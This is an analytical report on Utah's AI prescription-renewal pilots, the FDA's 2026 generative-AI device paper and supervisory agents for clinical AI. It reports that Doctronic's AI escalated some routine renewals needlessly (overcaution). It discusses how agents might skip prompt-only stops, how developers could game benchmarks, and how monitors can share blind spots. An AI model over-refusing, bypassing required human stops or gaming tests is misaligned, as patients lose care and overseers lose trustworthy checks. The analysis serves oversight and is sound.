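Under Schedule B, a patient first proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose. It then checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records from pharmacies. If Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a Utah-licensed doctor takes over.

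The AI next confirms what the drug is for and asks whether it is working. It asks about side effects, symptoms, allergies, recent illness and whether the patient has had the appropriate blood tests. It also reviews the patient's other medicines for interactions. It must escalate the case if the answers conflict, the request falls outside clinical guidelines, the case is too complex, or the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. Schedule B refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but doesn't specify them.

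Doctronic also proposed a second layer of self-checks, in which a language model reviews every patient conversation and other software looks for warning signs such as dangerous drug interactions. Schedule B does not identify the reviewing model, require its approval before release, or specify what share of problems it must catch.

All of these checks depend on the information the system has. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares a Surescripts record with a full health record. Surescripts lists the drugs a patient has received but may not include laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, or a specialist's note to stop a drug. If Ruth's spironolactone appeared in Surescripts, the interaction check should catch it, but the doctor who took over would still need to get her potassium result from somewhere else.

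The office considered making access to a full health record a condition of renewal. It decided instead that Doctronic should encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, and should record why any patient declines both. One reason was access to care, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Another was that ordinary practice often proceeds without a full record too. Utah pharmacists, for example, can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days based on their own records.

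The office conceded that this comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and talks to them in person. It also acknowledged that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers.

The memorandum relies heavily on the drug list to limit the risk, stating that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. However, the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests. The memorandum also proposes requiring a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list, but not for lisinopril or spironolactone.

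### Three phases of human review

Schedule B loosens the review as follows:

- **Phase one:** doctors review every renewal decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase two:** doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but only after the AI has acted.
- **Phase three:** doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

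Press accounts of phase two differ substantially. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a review of 10% of cases, which would be only 100 reviews for 1,000 patients.

Schedule B lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum scores. The state has to decide whether the results are good enough.

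The state later changed the condition for leaving phase one. Drugs now advance in groups, each after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must still approve each advance, according to its FAQ. The office has also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

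### What a review without errors can prove

Suppose the doctors find no serious error in the first 250 patients. If the true rate of serious errors is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result does not rule out, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

That is about 1.2% for 250 patients and about 0.24% for the 1,250 patients in the first two phases together. In 10,000 renewals, those rates would mean about 120 and 24 serious errors. Phase one could therefore have no serious errors and still not rule out an error rate that would be hard to accept for renewals made without a doctor's approval.

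The calculation assumes that all 250 cases are renewals. If the AI escalates 28% of requests, as it did in the first results, only 180 of the 250 cases test its decisions to renew, and the limit rises to about 1.7%.

It also assumes that the doctors would notice every serious error. If they noticed only half, finding none in 250 renewals would be compatible with a serious error rate of about 2.4%. It would set no limit on the rate of errors that the doctors have no way of seeing.

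The original plan also included few patients per drug, an average of 1.3 if 250 patients were spread over 190 drugs. A drug as risky as flecainide might not have appeared at all. The state removed flecainide after members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns and clinical experts advised on changes, so expert judgment addressed a risk that the sample was too small to assess.

Counting by group is a clear improvement. If the groups match the classes on the drug list, such as heart drugs and drugs that prevent clots, there are at least nine. A clean result would then put an upper limit of 1.2% on the rate within each group, and a good record with allergy tablets would no longer count toward heart drugs. But the new rule counts prescriptions instead of patients. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third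 drug. Several renewals for one person rest on the same health history, so they provide less evidence than the same number of renewals for different people.

The system may also change during the count. Schedule B allows regular updates to the system's safety settings and the use of clinical outcomes in its training. Schedule B doesn't require Doctronic to restart the count after an update, so the 250 cases could come from several versions.

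### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

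A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, according to Fierce Healthcare. The share of renewals found appropriate rises to 97% if approval by either physician counts. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither article gives the number of cases, so the uncertainty in the approval rate can't be calculated. If there were 200 requests, for example, about 144 would have led to a recommended renewal, and about four of those would have had neither physician's approval. The true approval rate could then be anywhere from about 93% to 99%.

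The 97% figure is also generous because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the AI's score but not lower it. For example, if both physicians had reviewed 100 recommended renewals and each had questioned nine, three of them the same, at least one physician would have approved 97, but both would have approved only 85. Still, doctors do disagree, and a request for more information doesn't prove that a renewal was wrong.

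The results allow a rough estimate of the self-check's catch rate, if a case counts as an error whenever a physician thought it needed more than a routine renewal. Per 1,000 requests, the AI correctly escalated about 193 such cases. By the first physician's judgment it missed 65, which gives a catch rate of about 75%. If a miss counts only when neither physician approved the case, the AI missed 22, and the catch rate is about 90%. This difference of 15 percentage points comes only from the rule for settling disagreements between the physicians. By either count, the AI also escalated about 87 requests that it could have renewed, or 11% to 12% of the routine ones.

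The state responded sensibly to the needless escalations. It called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was not rushing to reduce it. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more cases. If it did, the doctors would need to review the newly approved cases separately, as with a lower confidence threshold.

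Other safety data are reassuring but limited. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing a minor to moderate risk at most. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards substantially limit the risk of harm to typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefits patients.

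The state has started an independent review. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, lists a third-party evaluation and outside validation of Doctronic's data but gives no findings from either. Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. The pilot's original term ended in October 2026. The office approved another company that month and then updated its FAQ, which says the office decides whether the pilot continues but doesn't mention an extension or a move to phase two.

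### What agreement measures

The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Their agreement therefore shows that the AI drew a reasonable conclusion from its notes, but not that the notes were complete.

In Ruth's case, a reviewing doctor would see no interacting drugs and would probably approve the renewal, and the pilot would record that the doctor agreed with the AI. The doctor would have the same blind spot as the AI, so reviewing more cases in the same way would not reveal it.

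Some facts are missing because the AI can't collect them. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic can't measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, but a pharmacist can. The AI can ask for a home reading, but some patients have no monitor, and others may report an old number.

The requests for more information may be the most useful part of the results, because in those cases a physician noticed that something was missing. When the second physician disagreed with the first, the published figures count the renewal as appropriate. It would have been more informative to obtain the missing laboratory result and see which physician was right.

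Reviewers who know the AI's recommendation may also be inclined to accept it. In a stronger test, an outside clinician would interview a random sample of patients, read their full health records and decide on each renewal before seeing the AI's recommendation. The state could count the renewals that the clinician would have refused. If 300 such interviews produced no serious disagreement, the state could be 95% confident that the true rate of serious disagreement, including disagreement caused by missing information, was below about 1%.

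### The medical board's call for suspension

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about side effects, interactions, dose and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without this assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

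The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician reviewed every renewal in phase one, so the program was already operating at the standard of care. It also said that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. Officials invited the board to review the pilot's agreement and escalation rates.

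This answers the board's concern about patients in phase one, provided the reviewing doctors have enough information, but not the objection to later phases, in which the AI would act first. The agreement rates the state offered to share would not settle that objection either, for the reasons above.

The American College of Physicians focused on those later phases. In a letter to the board's chair, it objected to any proposal for an AI system to approve renewals without a physician's review at the time of approval. It noted that a refill request can be a chance to discover that a patient is getting worse.

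In response to the dispute, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the board set up a joint working group, and the office proposed new rules in its May memorandum. Patients taking certain drugs to prevent clots would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any positive answer would go to a physician. Those patients and long-term users of the steroid prednisone would also see a physician at set intervals. These rules would bring in new information, so they address the weakness in the original checks more directly than another review of the same notes would.

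In the memorandum, the office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for renewals. Michelle Mello of Stanford had criticized the contract as unclear about who is accountable for injuries, according to TechTarget. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than at the start.

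### The FDA's position

A state can waive its own licensing rules but not federal device law. Doctronic's agreement leaves the company responsible for any federal permission it needs. The company seems to need permission, because the FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device.

The FDA has nevertheless not intervened in the pilot. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA "has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene". Utah officials write in their FAQ that they coordinate with federal partners and that the pilots do not interfere with the FDA's jurisdiction.

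Unlike an authorization, a decision not to intervene doesn't require Doctronic to show the FDA that the system is safe and effective, and it produces no public summary like the one for LumineticsCore. Utah's phased review is therefore doing much of what a premarket study would normally do. A March 2026 analysis in JAMA Health Forum credited Utah with meaningful safeguards but found limited evidence from before the launch and called for independent evaluation, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

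### Legion Health and Nolla Health

Utah has since approved other pilots with narrower tasks and clearer pass marks. Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic, uses AI to renew prescriptions for long-term psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. The Utah Department of Commerce lists "hard stops" that send a patient straight to a clinician, including suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects and pregnancy.

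Nolla Health's AI goes further by diagnosing acne and issuing the first prescription. The state limits it to mild topical treatments. Its hard stops include patients under 18, severe acne, pregnancy and breastfeeding. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

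| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric drugs | Diagnose acne and prescribe skin treatments |
| Review before release | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case after release | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
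| Later review | 5% to 10% a month | Random monthly sample | Weekly sample |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95%, and no missed hard stops |
| Serious error rate still possible after a clean record | 1.2%, then 0.24% | 1.2%, then 0.24% | 3.0%, then 0.6% |

The pass mark for Nolla comes from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ, which describes the stages slightly differently. According to the FAQ, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, the pass mark applies across "hundreds of cases", and the final stage is a monthly sample of at least 10%.

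Legion's pass marks are demanding. To exceed 98% agreement in 250 requests, it can have no more than four disagreements. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing. Doctronic's first results would fail this test whether or not a second physician's approval counts as agreement, and they would pass Nolla's 95% mark only if it does. The comparison is rough, because the companies treat different patients and may define agreement differently. A state that sets a pass mark should also specify who reviews the cases and how to settle disagreements.

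An agreement rate counts all disagreements equally, from a missed blood test to a trivial detail. Nolla's rule on hard stops is better here because it counts the failures most likely to hurt someone. But the result is less informative if few patients should have triggered a stop. If there were only 20 among the first few hundred, a perfect record would still be compatible with a true miss rate of about 14%. A patient who didn't mention a pregnancy might also never be counted as a miss.

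The smaller samples for Nolla are easier to defend than they look, because a wrong acne cream usually does less harm than a wrong heart drug and patients can stop using it. But unlike with renewals, no doctor has already judged that the treatment suits the patient.

Utah has also made incident reporting stricter. Doctronic must report complaints and any harm "of which Participant becomes aware". For pilots like Nolla's, the state requires companies to report severe adverse events within 24 hours and return to full human review. As with reports to the FDA, both rules work only if someone connects the harm to the AI.

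The newer pilots also provide for outside review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to share de-identified data with auditors the office has vetted. The office says independent firms and academic organizations will review the decision logs and stress-test the safeguards. These audits can show whether Nolla counted its disagreements honestly and whether the hard stops work on cases the auditors choose. But the logs contain only what the AI recorded, and without names the auditors can't call patients or look up hospital records to find what the AI missed.

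## The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices

Utah tests its prescribing tools mainly by having doctors review the AI's decisions. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that outlines a wider set of tests. The paper contains 26 questions on risk, testing before release, monitoring afterward, foundation models and agentic systems (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*).

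The FDA says the paper is not guidance, proposes no policy change, and takes no position on whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Because the FDA can request only the minimum necessary information in a 510(k) review, a manufacturer might challenge a demand for the full set of tests. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts are also concerned about the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

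The FDA's central idea is to assess a device's competency much as medical boards assess doctors. Testers can't try every conversation a patient might have with a chatbot, just as an exam can't cover every patient a doctor might meet. The FDA would therefore start with standardized tests of a device's skills, which it calls benchmarking, then require clinical confirmation in more realistic conditions. Both would apply to the finished product rather than to the foundation model alone. A company couldn't rely on its supplier's test results, because its own prompts, rules and checker also affect what patients receive.

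### The two axes of risk

The FDA would place each function of a product on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts, in four steps:

- information that doesn't direct any action, such as a cardiovascular risk score;
- information that directs an action, such as telling someone to go to an emergency department;
- action under a clinician's supervision; and
- fully autonomous action.

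The other axis measures how much harm, from limited to severe, could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The higher a function is on both axes, the more evidence the FDA would expect. The law firm WSGR notes that the grid would not decide a product's legal risk class.

Innolitics lists some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while advising on how to adjust long-acting insulin is high, though both only provide information. An AI that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

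A function may move up the grid if patients use it, because they usually can't tell whether the output is right. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive. The FDA would also judge whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction.

The grid can be applied to three of the tools described earlier:

- **UpDoc** tells patients how much insulin to take, so it directs an action and a wrong output could cause severe harm. The patient still has to inject the dose, and a clinician has set the plan.
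- **Doctronic** acts under supervision while doctors approve each renewal. In phase two it would become fully autonomous, even if the software stayed the same. The possible harm depends on the drug, so a renewal of allergy tablets would sit much lower than one of a drug that prevents clots.
- **ChestLink** is harder to place. (It isn't a generative AI device, so the paper doesn't cover it, but the same questions arise.) A report of a normal X-ray doesn't tell anyone to do anything, but a doctor who receives it may stop looking for cancer.

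Manufacturers could disagree about cases like ChestLink's. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but argues that the line between directive and non-directive information "is not self-evident". It asks for objective criteria and worked examples.

A self-check should not lower a product's position on this grid. The consequence axis measures what happens once a wrong output has reached someone who relies on it, by which point any checker has already failed. Supervision by a clinician lowers a product's position on the independence axis, but a second model is not a clinician. A good checker makes wrong outputs less frequent, but neither axis measures frequency, so a manufacturer would have to show that benefit in the tests.

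### The ten benchmark elements

The FDA proposes ten elements for benchmarking and would choose among them based on a device's use and risk. The table pairs each element with an invented test for Ruth's renewal app.

| Element | What testers would look for | Example for Ruth's app |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Sends the right patients to a clinician, soon enough | Hands over when she reports an irregular heartbeat |
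| Scope | Keeps to its task under pressure, without refusing proper requests | Refuses to add a sleeping pill but still handles the lisinopril |
| Calibration and deferral | Signals uncertainty and defers when it should | Defers when guidelines disagree |
| Clinical knowledge | Applies current guidelines, interactions and warnings | Recognizes that lisinopril and spironolactone both raise potassium |
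| Information gathering | Asks follow-up questions and doesn't settle on an answer too early | Asks whether another clinic has prescribed anything new |
| Calculation | Handles doses, units and implausible values | Queries a potassium result of 50 instead of 5.0 |
| Communication | Uses clear language, without coercion or encouraging too much trust | Explains why a doctor needs to see her |
| Reliability | Gives consistent results when testers repeat or reword a case | Makes the same decision whichever drug she mentions first |
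| Subgroups | Works for people of different backgrounds, accents and literacy levels | Understands patients with limited English |
| Agentic skills | Recognizes tool errors, stays within limits and stops for human approval | Notices that the pharmacy record failed to load |

The agentic element would apply only to products that act as agents. The elements that test self-checking most directly are escalation, calibration and agentic skills.

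**Escalation.** Testers would count both missed and unnecessary escalations, because sending every patient to an emergency department also does harm. They would also measure how long a device takes to escalate as a conversation develops. Suppose Ruth mentions weakness in her second answer and an irregular heartbeat in her fifth. An app that hands over at once is safer than one that first finishes its twelve questions, but both would pass a test that checked only whether they escalated. The FDA also wants to know whether a device gives false reassurance, for example when a patient says "it's probably nothing, isn't it?"

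How readily a device should escalate depends on how much worse a missed case is than a needless referral. If a missed case does harm *U*, a needless referral does harm *V*, and *p* is the probability that the patient needs a doctor, escalation does less expected harm when:

*p* > *V* / (*U* + *V*)

If missing a case is 50 times as bad as making an unnecessary referral, the app should escalate whenever *p*, the probability of a case, is above 1/51, or about 2%. For an acne cream the ratio might be much lower, and the app could reasonably refer fewer people. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wants the FDA to consider the harm from both missed cases and unnecessary referrals. Someone would still have to choose the ratio, and a company that pays for the referrals has a reason to choose a low one.

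**Calibration and deferral.** The formula works only if the app's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the app puts *p* at 1% for a group of 1,000 patients when the true figure is 4%. It renews all their prescriptions and misses 40 patients who needed a doctor, which is as bad as 2,000 needless referrals, whereas escalating the whole group would have caused only 960.

The FDA would count false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure. Ordinary exam questions can't test this well because each has one accepted answer. Testers would need cases in which experts disagree or advice has recently changed. They would also have to agree beforehand on when deferring is the right response.

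Even a perfectly calibrated app could approve Ruth's renewal, because most patients with a record like hers can renew safely. The information-gathering element is more likely to expose the problem. If the app only asks about "blood pressure tablets", a tester can see that it often misses drugs from other clinics.

**Agentic skills.** An agent may receive an empty medication list because a patient takes no other drugs or because the pharmacy server failed. If it can't tell the difference, it may conclude from a failed search that the patient takes no other drugs. Testers can create such faults deliberately, as Zhan, Zeng and colleagues did in the experiment described earlier.

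The FDA also wants agents to stop for a human before irreversible actions. Whether an agent should stop therefore depends on what counts as irreversible. A company could argue that a pharmacy can cancel a prescription until the patient collects it, so the agent needn't stop before sending one. A regulator could reply that nobody will cancel a mistaken prescription unless someone notices the error. The definition matters for Doctronic because, in its second phase, a doctor no longer approves prescriptions before their release.

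How the product enforces a stop also affects how testers should check it. If the pharmacy system rejects any prescription without a clinician's signature, a few attempts can confirm that the block works. If the stop is only an instruction in the agent's prompt, testers have to measure how often the agent follows it. An agent that followed the instruction 99% of the time would skip the stop in 100 of 10,000 renewals.

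None of the ten elements is a catch rate, the share of the agent's errors that the checker catches. Testing the finished product shows how many errors get through, but not how many the checker stopped. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time with no checker lets through as many errors as one that is wrong 10% of the time with a checker that catches 90% of them. If an update lowers that catch rate to 60%, the second product lets through errors in 4% of cases instead of 1%. Testers could measure the checker's contribution by running the same benchmark with the checker on and off.

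### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks can't fully show how a device will perform with real patients and staff. The FDA therefore describes five kinds of clinical confirmation, in order of increasing rigor and patient exposure. The last column of the table covers whether each would have revealed Ruth's missing spironolactone.

| Method | How it works | Would it reveal the missing drug? |
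|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Testers run the device on past patient data, adding synthetic cases where data are scarce | Yes, if they also have the heart clinic's records |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs on live cases, but its outputs stay out of care | Only if someone compares its decision with fuller information |
| Standardized patients | Trained actors play patients | Yes, if an actor has a second drug to disclose when asked |
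| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians grade the device's work on real cases | No, if they see only what the app recorded |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow patients who use the device, sometimes in a randomized trial | Possibly, if enough patients take part |

Shadow deployment works better for ChestLink than for a chatbot. A hospital can run X-ray software without patients knowing, but a renewal app has to question the patient, and its questions may change what the patient does. Past records have a similar limit because they don't contain answers to questions that nobody asked at the time.

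Using actors avoids both problems. Testers could have 60 actors play patients who take a second drug and mention it only if the app asks about other clinics or new medicines. If the app found the drug every time, the testers could be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than about 5% of such cases. This estimate applies only to patients who would answer as the actors did, and real patients may forget or misunderstand.

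The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. That is reasonable for rare errors, because even a large trial may not contain any. In the earlier example, 0.2% of renewals were false passes. If one in ten of those caused serious harm, a trial with 2,000 renewals would have about a two-thirds chance of recording no serious harm. A trial is still the best way to learn whether patients take their tablets more regularly or wait less for a doctor.

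WSGR points out that the FDA has not settled how large these studies should be or what to compare the device with. For open-ended outputs, the options include a panel of clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or an average clinician. Suppose 100 patients need to see a doctor before renewal. If the panel identifies all of them, and the average clinician and the app each identify 85, the app matches the clinician but falls short of the panel.

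The FDA also asks whether a device should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would otherwise receive, which may be a long wait or nothing. This comparison would help Doctronic, since many Utah adults have no regular doctor. A fair test would need evidence of what those patients do without the app, because some might see a pharmacist, who would ask about other medicines.

For supervised tools, the FDA suggests that testers may need to assess the clinician and the AI as a team. UpDoc's results with physicians double-checking it would then be evidence for the supervised app, but not for the app working alone.

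### Who grades the answers

In most of these tests, a grader has to decide whether the device was right. Under the FDA's proposed principles, the manufacturer would set its methods and pass marks in advance and use scoring guides based on clinical guidelines or checked by experts. Graders, including AI graders, would be independent of both the manufacturer and the foundation model's developer.

If Ruth's app ran on an OpenAI model, the company therefore couldn't use another OpenAI model to grade it. This would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A grader from another developer could satisfy the FDA's rule and still approve many of the app's mistakes.

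Innolitics sells testing services to device companies and has asked the FDA since 2024 to accept AI graders. It argues that AI graders would make better use of expensive experts. In its example, a company would have people grade 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and train a model on those grades to evaluate the rest. Innolitics also recommends validating the AI grader against a human-graded sample.

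That sample allows a correction for the grader's mistakes. If the grader marks a share *a* of outputs as wrong, catches a share *s* of real errors and wrongly flags a share *f* of correct outputs, the true error rate is:

(*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the grader marks 150 of 10,000 outputs (1.5%) as wrong. Based on the human sample, the grader catches an estimated 40% of errors and wrongly flags 0.5% of correct outputs. The true error rate is then (0.015 − 0.005) / (0.40 − 0.005), or about 2.5%, which means the app made about 250 errors.

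The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimate of the grader's catch rate. At an error rate of 2.5%, the human-graded sample of 1,000 contains about 25 errors, of which the grader caught 10. Its true catch rate could be from about 21% to 61%, which puts the app's error rate between about 1.6% and 4.9%. Clinicians would have to grade more errors to narrow this range.

Innolitics' 2024 proposal to the FDA had engineers and radiologists audit the AI grader, with a target of over 95% acceptance. The grader in this example would agree with clinicians on 98% of outputs but miss 60% of the errors.

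### Test sets that the manufacturer can't see

A published benchmark lets the FDA compare products on the same cases, but the foundation model may have learned the answers during training. The FDA lists this problem, called contamination, along with two others. A benchmark may become so easy that good products all score about the same, or its cases may differ from the patients who will use the device.

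Contamination can change results substantially. If a model gets 80% of new questions right but has memorized the answers to 30% of the test, it will score 86%, and its error rate will appear to be 14% instead of 20%.

The FDA asks whether qualified third parties could hold secret test sets, run parts of the tests, review the results or provide expert graders. WSGR reports that the agency cites two programs as possible models, one that accredits testing laboratories and one that qualifies tools for evaluating devices. Neither currently covers the competency of generative AI.

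This would come closest to external validation, because the developer would not choose the cases or control the answers. The laboratory would have to limit how often a developer could take the test. A developer that submitted 20 equally good versions to a 500-case test and reported only the best score could gain about two percentage points by luck. It could also learn which errors to fix just to score better on the test. The laboratory should report every attempt and regularly replace some of the cases.

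Secret cases also have to include the right kinds of error. A set built from complete medical records would test whether the app can use the information it has about Ruth, but not whether it would find out about the spironolactone.

### Supervisory agents

For monitoring after release, the FDA suggests repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and watching for declines in performance. It also asks whether supervisory agents could help. In the same section of the paper, the agency raises the more disputed idea of accepting greater uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterward.

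A supervisory agent could help clinicians find far more errors in the same number of reviews. Suppose Ruth's app makes 20 false passes in 10,000 renewals and clinicians have time to review 500. A random sample of 500 would contain about one false pass. If the agent selected 500 suspicious renewals that included half of the false passes, the clinicians could find ten.

The app, its checker and the supervisory agent would all have missed the other ten errors. Reviewing another 500 renewals chosen at random from the unselected ones would probably reveal none of them, so a company could easily conclude that the supervisory agent had found every error.

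The FDA asks how to evaluate the supervisory agent, but doesn't propose an answer. A good start would be to measure the same things as for a checker, namely its catch rate, its false alarm rate and the overlap between its misses and those of the product it monitors. Testers could insert errors chosen by an outside group, including cases with missing information, and check the agent's decisions against later blood tests and hospital records. Adding another AI to monitor the supervisory agent wouldn't solve the problem, because that AI would need to be evaluated too.

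### The foundation model master file

Developers would be able to describe their foundation models in a voluntary, confidential file called a Foundation Model Device Master File. Device manufacturers could refer to it in their applications with the developer's permission.

According to Innolitics, the FDA would like the file to include the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care, its results for different groups of people, and its safeguards. Reviewers could use one file for many products.

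For a self-checking product, the file could help the FDA judge whether the agent and its checker are likely to share blind spots. A reviewer with files for both models might find that one was derived from the other, or that both were trained on much of the same data. But the file is confidential, so the manufacturer might never see this information. The manufacturer would still need to run both models on the same cases and count the errors they share.

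Developers may also see little reason to take part. The FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the program useful. Innolitics suggests that a developer could use a master file to attract medical customers. That could work for companies that want to sell to device makers, but a developer with a large general business might not find it worthwhile.

### What commenters asked for

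The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA intends the discussion paper to inform future guidance.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, foundation model developers and health systems, wants the grid to guide how much evidence a company needs. It opposes using it to assign a product to a legal class or a route to market, and warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design their products around the categories instead of the real risks. A boundary may still be justified at the point where Doctronic moved from supervised to autonomous renewals, because a wrong renewal can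 then reach the pharmacy before any doctor sees it.

The Chamber also objects to treating a function as riskier just because patients use it. It argues that the FDA should consider whether "adequate safeguards" apply before an output influences a clinical decision. That argument is fair for a tool that prepares questions for a later appointment, where a doctor will be present. For an agent that acts without a clinician, the main safeguard may be its own checker. If the FDA accepted the argument without testing the checker, a company could claim a lower risk and qualify for a lighter test based on a self-check that nobody outside the company had examined.

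The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency", and lists recognizing when to escalate as one such task. Task-specific tests would suit self-checks well, because a good overall score can hide poor escalation. The Chamber also asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would provide enough evidence, and wants industry and standards bodies to help develop the tests. Their technical knowledge would be useful, but companies that help write the tests shouldn't also choose the secret cases.

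Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be accountable for the safety and performance of these devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. Doctors have good reason to resist blame for a model they can't inspect, but a company can be responsible for its product's performance without also being the one to evaluate it. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation.

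Device makers and hospitals disagreed about monitoring before the paper came out. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, told the FDA that existing quality rules provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation, according to MedTech Dive. The American Hospital Association argued that gaps remain in monitoring devices after deployment, the trade magazine 24x7 reports. It made the argument in AHA (2025), a response to an FDA request for comment on measuring how AI devices perform in real use.

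Opinion was similarly split over review before release. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market. The existing quality rules let each company choose the errors it tests for, so they would not give the FDA a catch rate it could compare across products.

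## ADVOCATE: a separate AI system to supervise clinical agents

The FDA has asked how to evaluate supervisory agents, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), another federal agency, is funding one through its ADVOCATE program (Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation). The program aims to produce an FDA-authorized AI agent that manages heart failure between clinic visits, with a second AI system to monitor and control it.

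ARPA-H announced the teams in September 2026. The program has a budget of $62.7 million over four years, with up to $33.7 million in the first. It has produced no clinical results yet.

### The teams and the deadline

Doctors treat heart failure with four classes of drugs, which they introduce and increase gradually while checking kidney function, blood tests and blood pressure. Hodson (2026) reports in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* that only about 1% of eligible patients in large registries were on target doses of at least three of the classes. An agent that adjusted doses remotely could help many of the others. But as Atman's co-founder Rahul Deo points out in the same article, one wrong adjustment can put a patient in the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or an abnormal heart rhythm.

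| Role | Team | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-facing agent | Atman Health | A language model talks to patients, and a rules engine makes the clinical decisions |
| Patient-facing agent | Tempus AI | Extends its Olivia health app with continuous monitoring and deeper analysis when a patient's health changes |
| Patient-facing agent | UpDoc | A language model talks to patients, and rules validate each proposed action |
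| Supervisor | Stanford University | Three stages of automated review |
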